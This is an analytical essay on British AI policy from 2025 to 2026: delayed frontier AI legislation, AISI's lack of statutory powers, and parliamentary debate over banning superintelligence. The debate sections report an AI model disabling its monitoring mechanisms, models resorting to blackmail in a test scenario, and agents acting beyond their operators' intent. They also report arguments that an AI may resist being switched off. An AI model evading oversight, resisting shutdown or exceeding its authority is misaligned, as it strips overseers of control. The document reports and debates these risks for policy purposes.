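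In a written statement on 24 February, Kyle (2025) told MPs that the new name reflected priorities the team "have always focused on". In a letter to Onwurah the same day, Kyle (2025) said other DSIT programmes would deal with bias. He announced only one addition, a team to research criminal misuse with the Home Office.

Kyle's claim of continuity is fairly convincing, because he kept the risk that AI systems might escape human control on the institute's list. But if AISI had never worked on bias or free speech, he had little need to tell a security conference that it would not start. He was probably addressing an American audience, as the US Vice President, JD Vance, had attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" in Paris that week. Britain had hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed the communiqué at the second in Seoul. In April, Lord Clement-Jones asked Vallance whether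 the Government was now going backwards, and Vallance said it most certainly was not. Kyle could rename the institute and restate its remit in a speech abroad because Parliament had not yet passed the law that would have fixed both.

### A bigger bill, later

On 29 April, Vallance said that the bill would deal with artificial general intelligence and "new, cutting-edge AI", and would leave everything else to existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Less than six weeks later, *The Guardian* reported, as Tech Monitor summarised it, that Kyle now wanted a wider bill covering both safety and copyright in the next parliamentary session. It would not be ready for the next King's Speech, which sources thought might come in May 2026. *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (Hockley, 2025) notes that reports called the bill "comprehensive".

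Including copyright in the bill gave copyright campaigners the prospect of legislation. It also meant that a short law covering a few developers would have to wait for a copyright settlement, which ministers did not have.

On 21 July, Clement-Jones quoted Kyle's Munich speech to Vallance, including the line that the harms were "happening right now", and asked why regulation was not more urgent (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Vallance agreed that it was urgent and cited the Online Safety Act, the new data Act and a policing bill, none of which regulates the development of frontier models. Viscount Colville, a crossbencher, said that Google and others had promised not to release frontier models without a card explaining how they had been tested, but that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without one in March. He asked whether this strengthened the case for putting safety testing into law. Vallance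 replied by describing AISI's work. Almost a year after Kyle had promised to launch the consultation shortly, Vallance told the House, "if we rush the consultation, we will get this wrong".

Kendall replaced Kyle in September. In November, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister in Kendall's department, told Holmes that the Government does not speculate about future sessions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025). In her next answer, she said that AI "is already regulated in the UK", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

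### Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes had a bill of his own, a private member's bill, which any member can introduce but which rarely becomes law without government support. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records its first reading, a formality without debate, on 4 March 2025 and no later stage.

Holmes's bill would have created a central AI authority and placed duties on companies in every sector. He often gave the example of a jobseeker who keeps missing the shortlist because software rejects her, and who does not know that the employer uses it. Labour's bill would not have helped her because it covered only the developers of the most powerful models, while Holmes wanted rules that applied to employers.

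Vallance answered that existing regulators are the experts in their own fields. Holmes replied that recruitment has no competent regulator, so she would have nowhere to complain. Vallance did not name one, though he said departments were working on AI's effect on jobs. Holmes also cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In that research, 72% of respondents said specific regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

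### Whether to wait

Several of the ministers' arguments for waiting work better against Holmes's bill than against the one Labour had promised. A general AI law might well duplicate what medical or financial regulators already do. But no regulator covers frontier models, as Vallance had told Patel, so Lloyd's answer in November did not address Labour's bill. Warnings about Europe have the same weakness. One peer who advises small AI companies told Lloyd that the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the formation of new AI firms, and that a high-risk system could cost up to €500,000 a year in compliance. Such costs would hurt start-ups, but Kyle's proposals were for a handful of developers, some of them among the richest companies in the world.

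The speed at which AI changes is a better reason for care. If Parliament had defined powerful models in 2024 by the amount of computing used to train them, it might have missed a model that used as little as DeepSeek's. But an Act can leave such thresholds to regulations, which ministers can revise without a new bill. Fast progress also makes waiting riskier, because more powerful models come out in the meantime.

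Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, and they could respond to a British law by delaying the release of models in Britain or by refusing AISI early access to them. Ministers barely mentioned this possibility in 2025, though Twycross wrote in her letter that legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security".

There is a little evidence on how companies would react. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith uses the figures to argue against regulation. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%, and the figure for the EU, which has one, was only slightly higher. This suggests that most companies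 would go on selling to Britain. It is weaker evidence that AISI would keep its access to unreleased models, which companies can withdraw without losing customers.

### Burnham's government

The next session opened in 2026 without the comprehensive bill. On 16 July a peer pointed out that AISI could not compel companies to cooperate and asked when regulation would come. The minister cited a "regulation for growth Bill", intended to make regulation support economic growth, and said "we will legislate where we need to", according to Westminster Brief.

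Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister that summer and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet. Pressure for a law grew in September after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and after reports that AI agents had attacked government websites in several countries. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes Narayan as saying at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said that Britain lacked the power and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at essentially all intellectual tasks), and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

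John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law, since training on unlicensed work is unlikely to be a crime. The argument was also odd coming from a government that had spent much of the previous year calling the same copyright law unfit for the digital age, and it does not help with models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that ministers had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to models before release. They had succeeded, but the phrase implies that access had been in doubt. He was also considering additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, such as the reporting of near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)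 said these might cover AI systems that evade human oversight in hospitals and utilities.

In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws on child labour had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. That is a good argument for having inspectors, but AISI, unlike the factory inspectors, has no Act to enforce and no right to enter companies' premises.

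A week later the Government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what sounds like a modest measure for learning how AI-related security incidents happen, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith thought it gave ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. If a power company used a model, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier. She objected that the Government had introduced the amendment at the last substantive stage for making changes. If she is right about the clause, ministers were close to getting the compulsory testing proposed in the 2024 plan without a frontier AI bill, though only for models that essential services use.

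The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of statutory powers to see models and halt their deployment. The cross-party committee of MPs praised AISI but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will share models before release, disclose incidents or act when AISI disagrees with their safety assessments. It recommended targeted legislation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

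On 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new AI law. He told the BBC that if Britain legislated, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The head of MI6 had just called for testing before release to become the norm, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds thought it would be counter-productive to make testing before release a legal duty. According to City AM, that duty had been the main purpose of the bill.

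## Members who warned of superintelligence

By autumn 2025 ministers would no longer say when the frontier AI bill might appear. Some members were now asking about a larger danger, that a company might build superintelligence and lose control of it. Outside Parliament, Kyle had told a conference in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

In his annual threat update on 16 October, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, gave these members an official statement they could quote. He said that MI5, the domestic security service, needed to think about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, reproduced the passage. McCallum called himself a tech optimist on the whole and said he was not forecasting Hollywood film scenarios. He said AI might never "mean" harm, but it would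 be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. He was describing a possible future risk and gave no example of a present one.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that was also lobbying members, wants a law to regulate the most powerful AI systems and, in particular, a ban on developing superintelligence. The Library reported that the group had the support of over 100 parliamentarians, citing its campaign statement as of 22 December 2025. Lord Clement-Jones gave a fuller list of its proposals the next month, which also included prohibiting certain dangerous capabilities, making developers demonstrate safety before deployment, and licensing advanced AI. A member could support some of these proposals without the others, so the Library's figure does not show that 100 members supported a ban.

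That figure also comes from the campaign itself. Hansard shows, more narrowly, that four peers acknowledged ControlAI's support or briefings in debates in January 2026. An MP noticed ControlAI staff in the public gallery in December 2025, but the member who opened that debate thanked a different group, PauseAI, for helping him prepare.

### Six written questions and a debate

Between the MI5 speech and the end of 2025, members raised superintelligence or loss of control at least seven times, four in the Lords and three in the Commons.

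| Date of answer | Setting | Question | Minister's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Lords, written | What did the Government make of the MI5 remarks? | Lord Hanson: loss of control "poses serious risks" |
| 7 November | Lords, written | Baroness Eaton (Conservative): have ministers assessed the risk of superintelligence to national security? | Baroness Lloyd: it "must be taken seriously" |
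| 12 November | Lords, written | What legal powers are ministers considering over superintelligence? | Lloyd: further steps "where required" |
| 3 December | Commons, written | How will DSIT monitor and regulate superintelligence? | Kanishka Narayan: AISI is building an evidence base |
| 10 December | Commons, debate | Iqbal Mohamed (independent): AI safety | Narayan: regulate most AI "at the point of use" |
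| 17 December | Lords, written | Lord Robathan (Conservative): what are the risks of superintelligence? | Lloyd: it "must be taken seriously" |
| 17 December | Commons, written | Should ministers mitigate the risk that MI5 described? | Narayan: it "warrants close attention" |

Seven is a minimum, and a difference of one does not show that peers worried more than MPs. A single member can ask a written question, while sixteen MPs made speeches in the December debate.

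Two of the questions clearly show MI5's influence. According to Parallel Parliament, the peer who wrote to the Home Office cited McCallum's speech by date, and the last question in the table repeats McCallum's wording almost exactly.

DSIT's answers were repetitive. When Eaton asked whether the Government had carried out a risk assessment, Lloyd did not say. She replied that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, that the possibility must be taken seriously, and that AISI was there to build an evidence base (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Five days later, she used the same sentence about debate and uncertainty in answer to a peer who asked what powers ministers were considering, and she named none. Narayan used it on 3 December, and Lloyd sent it to Robathan a fortnight after that (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

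### The case for limits

Mohamed, the MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened the debate on 10 December in Westminster Hall, a second Commons chamber where MPs can discuss a subject but not vote on it. In his speech, published on Parallel Parliament (2025), he promised to cover the good, the bad and "the potential end of the world".

He began his argument about the last of these with the companies' stated aims, which are to build AI that equals or exceeds the most capable people in every field and to use AI to speed up their research. Many experts therefore expect superintelligence to follow soon after AI reaches human level.

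Nobody yet knows how to control such a system. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, said that people do not fully understand even today's models. Developers train them on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so they cannot tell from the code what a model will do in a new situation. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, explained the danger more fully in a later debate. An AI with almost any long-term goal may seek more resources and protection against being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal. If it also plans better than the people in charge of it, they may not be able to stop it.

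Competition discourages caution, because a company that slows down to solve this problem may lose to one that does not. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, called this competition an apparent arms race, and Labour's Neil Duncan-Jordan objected that a handful of companies were deciding humanity's future behind closed doors. So the state has to set the limits. Mohamed asked for an AI bill and perhaps a dedicated select committee. Lake went further, calling for a global prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and people have some democratic control over it. He said this would need the United States and China, and asked the Government to bring them to another safety summit.

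The members' claims about the companies' aims and about competition are fairly easy to support. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, later pointed out that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

The claim about control is harder to establish. Mohamed quoted the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton as putting the existential threat above 50%, and in January another member attributed an estimate of 10% to 25% to the head of Anthropic. These are personal judgements that nobody has a way to check.

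There is also some experimental evidence. Lake cited tests in which Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, found an OpenAI model trying to disable the mechanisms that monitored it. The Library described a study in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail in a fictional company. Such tests show that models sometimes deceive people in situations designed to put them under pressure, which is a good reason to worry about more capable models. The tests do not show how often this would happen elsewhere. The Library reported that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control, though some had begun to show rudimentary forms of the abilities they would need. Mohamed's example of CICERO, Meta's AI for the board game *Diplomacy*, was weaker evidence, because good human players also make and break alliances.

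### Ministers and other doubters

Narayan did not use the word "superintelligence" in his reply, but his speech and the written answers together make a reasonable case for not legislating yet. A law against superintelligence would have to define it, and experts disagree about what it is and whether present methods could produce it. If Parliament guessed wrong, it might restrict useful research and miss the real danger.

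Most of the harm AI does today occurs where people use it, such as in hiring or lending, and regulators already have laws to enforce there. AISI studies loss of control. One of its teams designs ways to stop models from evading oversight, and another funds research into making models do what people intend. If the danger grows, ministers should have better evidence for a law and for persuading other countries to act.

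This is a good answer to someone worried about biased recruitment software, but it does not address loss of control, since an AI could escape its developer before anyone has used it. In January, Clement-Jones asked Lord Leong, a government whip, whether regulating use gave developers "a free pass". Leong replied that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the Government was still working out which to regulate. His reply was candid, but Labour had promised a law for developers eighteen months earlier.

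Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, objected to international limits. He said it was "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to think that hostile states would observe them, and that Britain needed AI for its defence. Lake had not explained how anyone would check whether countries complied.

Of the twelve backbenchers who spoke after Mohamed, only Lake and Duncan-Jordan mentioned superintelligence by name. Most MPs in the debate talked about present harms instead, such as scams, deepfakes, threats to novelists' incomes and chatbots that give dangerous health advice. Nobody told Mohamed that he was distracting MPs from those harms. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described the AI copy of himself that he had launched for constituents and then shut down. People could trick it into saying untrue things until he restricted it, after which it was much less useful.

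Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, came closest to disagreeing. He said most of the harms members had raised were old ones that AI made quicker and easier to cause, and compared regulating the technology to regulating the wheel instead of the car. He treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most tasks, as a separate question.

### The Lords in January 2026

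AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, a day after the last of those written answers, so the report cannot have prompted any of the seven interventions. The institute reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving, and warned that, in the worst case, unintended behaviour could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Peers could now quote the Government's scientists as well as MI5, and they raised superintelligence on at least four days between 8 January and 3 February.

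On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, called on ministers to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Leong accepted none of these demands, though he said that the real danger was "failing to think enough". Baroness Bennett, a Green, said there was a great deal of hype, and that more and more experts doubted whether language models could lead to human-level intelligence. She was more worried about relying on AI when a power cut or a severed cable could disable it. Baroness Kidron thought Britain would become dependent on American suppliers long before any dramatic accident, but she also wanted more power for AISI.

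Three weeks later Hunt asked what plans ministers had for an international moratorium. In the debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), he argued that no country, including the United States and China, has an interest in losing control of its military systems or infrastructure. Countries had agreed on nuclear arms in the 1980s and on chemical weapons in the 1990s. Clement-Jones added the example of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and said that every country had signed it within two years. In fact, it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it, which was still a remarkable success but slow by the standards of AI.

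Several peers doubted that a moratorium would work. Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable and asked the Government to consider compulsory testing by AISI. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, would have welcomed a moratorium but did not expect one while Donald Trump was President. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, said that North Korea had built nuclear weapons even though these need huge, visible facilities, and that superintelligence would be easier to hide. He would rather the West built it first. But Lord Goldsmith had told peers on 8 January that the most advanced systems depend on scarce chips in massive data centres, which governments could monitor. Markham's argument is stronger if developers learn to use as few chips as DeepSeek did. It also depends on whoever builds superintelligence first being able to control it, which Hunt's supporters did not accept.

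Lloyd neither accepted nor rejected the moratorium. She said that the Government thought close collaboration with AI companies was "the best way to proceed".

### How ministers' wording changed

Ministers' language at first became a little more sceptical. In 2025 Lloyd had written that the possibility of superintelligence must be taken seriously. On 26 January, when Hunt asked how the Government would regulate it, she told him that people were still debating its definition and "whether it is achievable", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Baroness Harding, a Conservative, proposed a commission like the one Mary Warnock led in the 1980s. Warnock's commission recommended that scientists should not experiment on human embryos older than 14 days, when they could keep embryos alive for only about two days. This precedent is a good reply to the argument that superintelligence is too uncertain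 to plan for. Harding worried that AISI studied what AI does and not what it should do, and Lloyd answered by describing AISI's research.

Eight days later Leong told Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 January he had given the same date for AGI, a less demanding threshold. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within a couple of years, which overstated what he had said. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, replied that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and asked why small British AI firms could not win government contracts.

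The larger change came after several incidents that summer. Ministers were now describing things that had happened, as well as a possibility that experts took seriously. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 7 September that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported cases, though none of the agents was superintelligent.

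The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Its role in the drafting is clearer evidence of the group's influence than its list of supporters. The bill would create criminal offences and oblige ministers to seek a global ban. It covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or subvert human authorities. That definition avoids the dispute about what counts as intelligence, but a court might find it hard to apply to an unfinished system.

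Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Burnham to support the bill. The Government said it was not the right approach. According to Breese, Narayan claimed a few weeks later that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, basing this on his points about copyright and data centres.

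On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that countries must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls this a "core principle". The principle is closer to what Hunt asked for than anything Lloyd offered him in January, but governments could endorse it without stopping any company from trying to build superintelligence.
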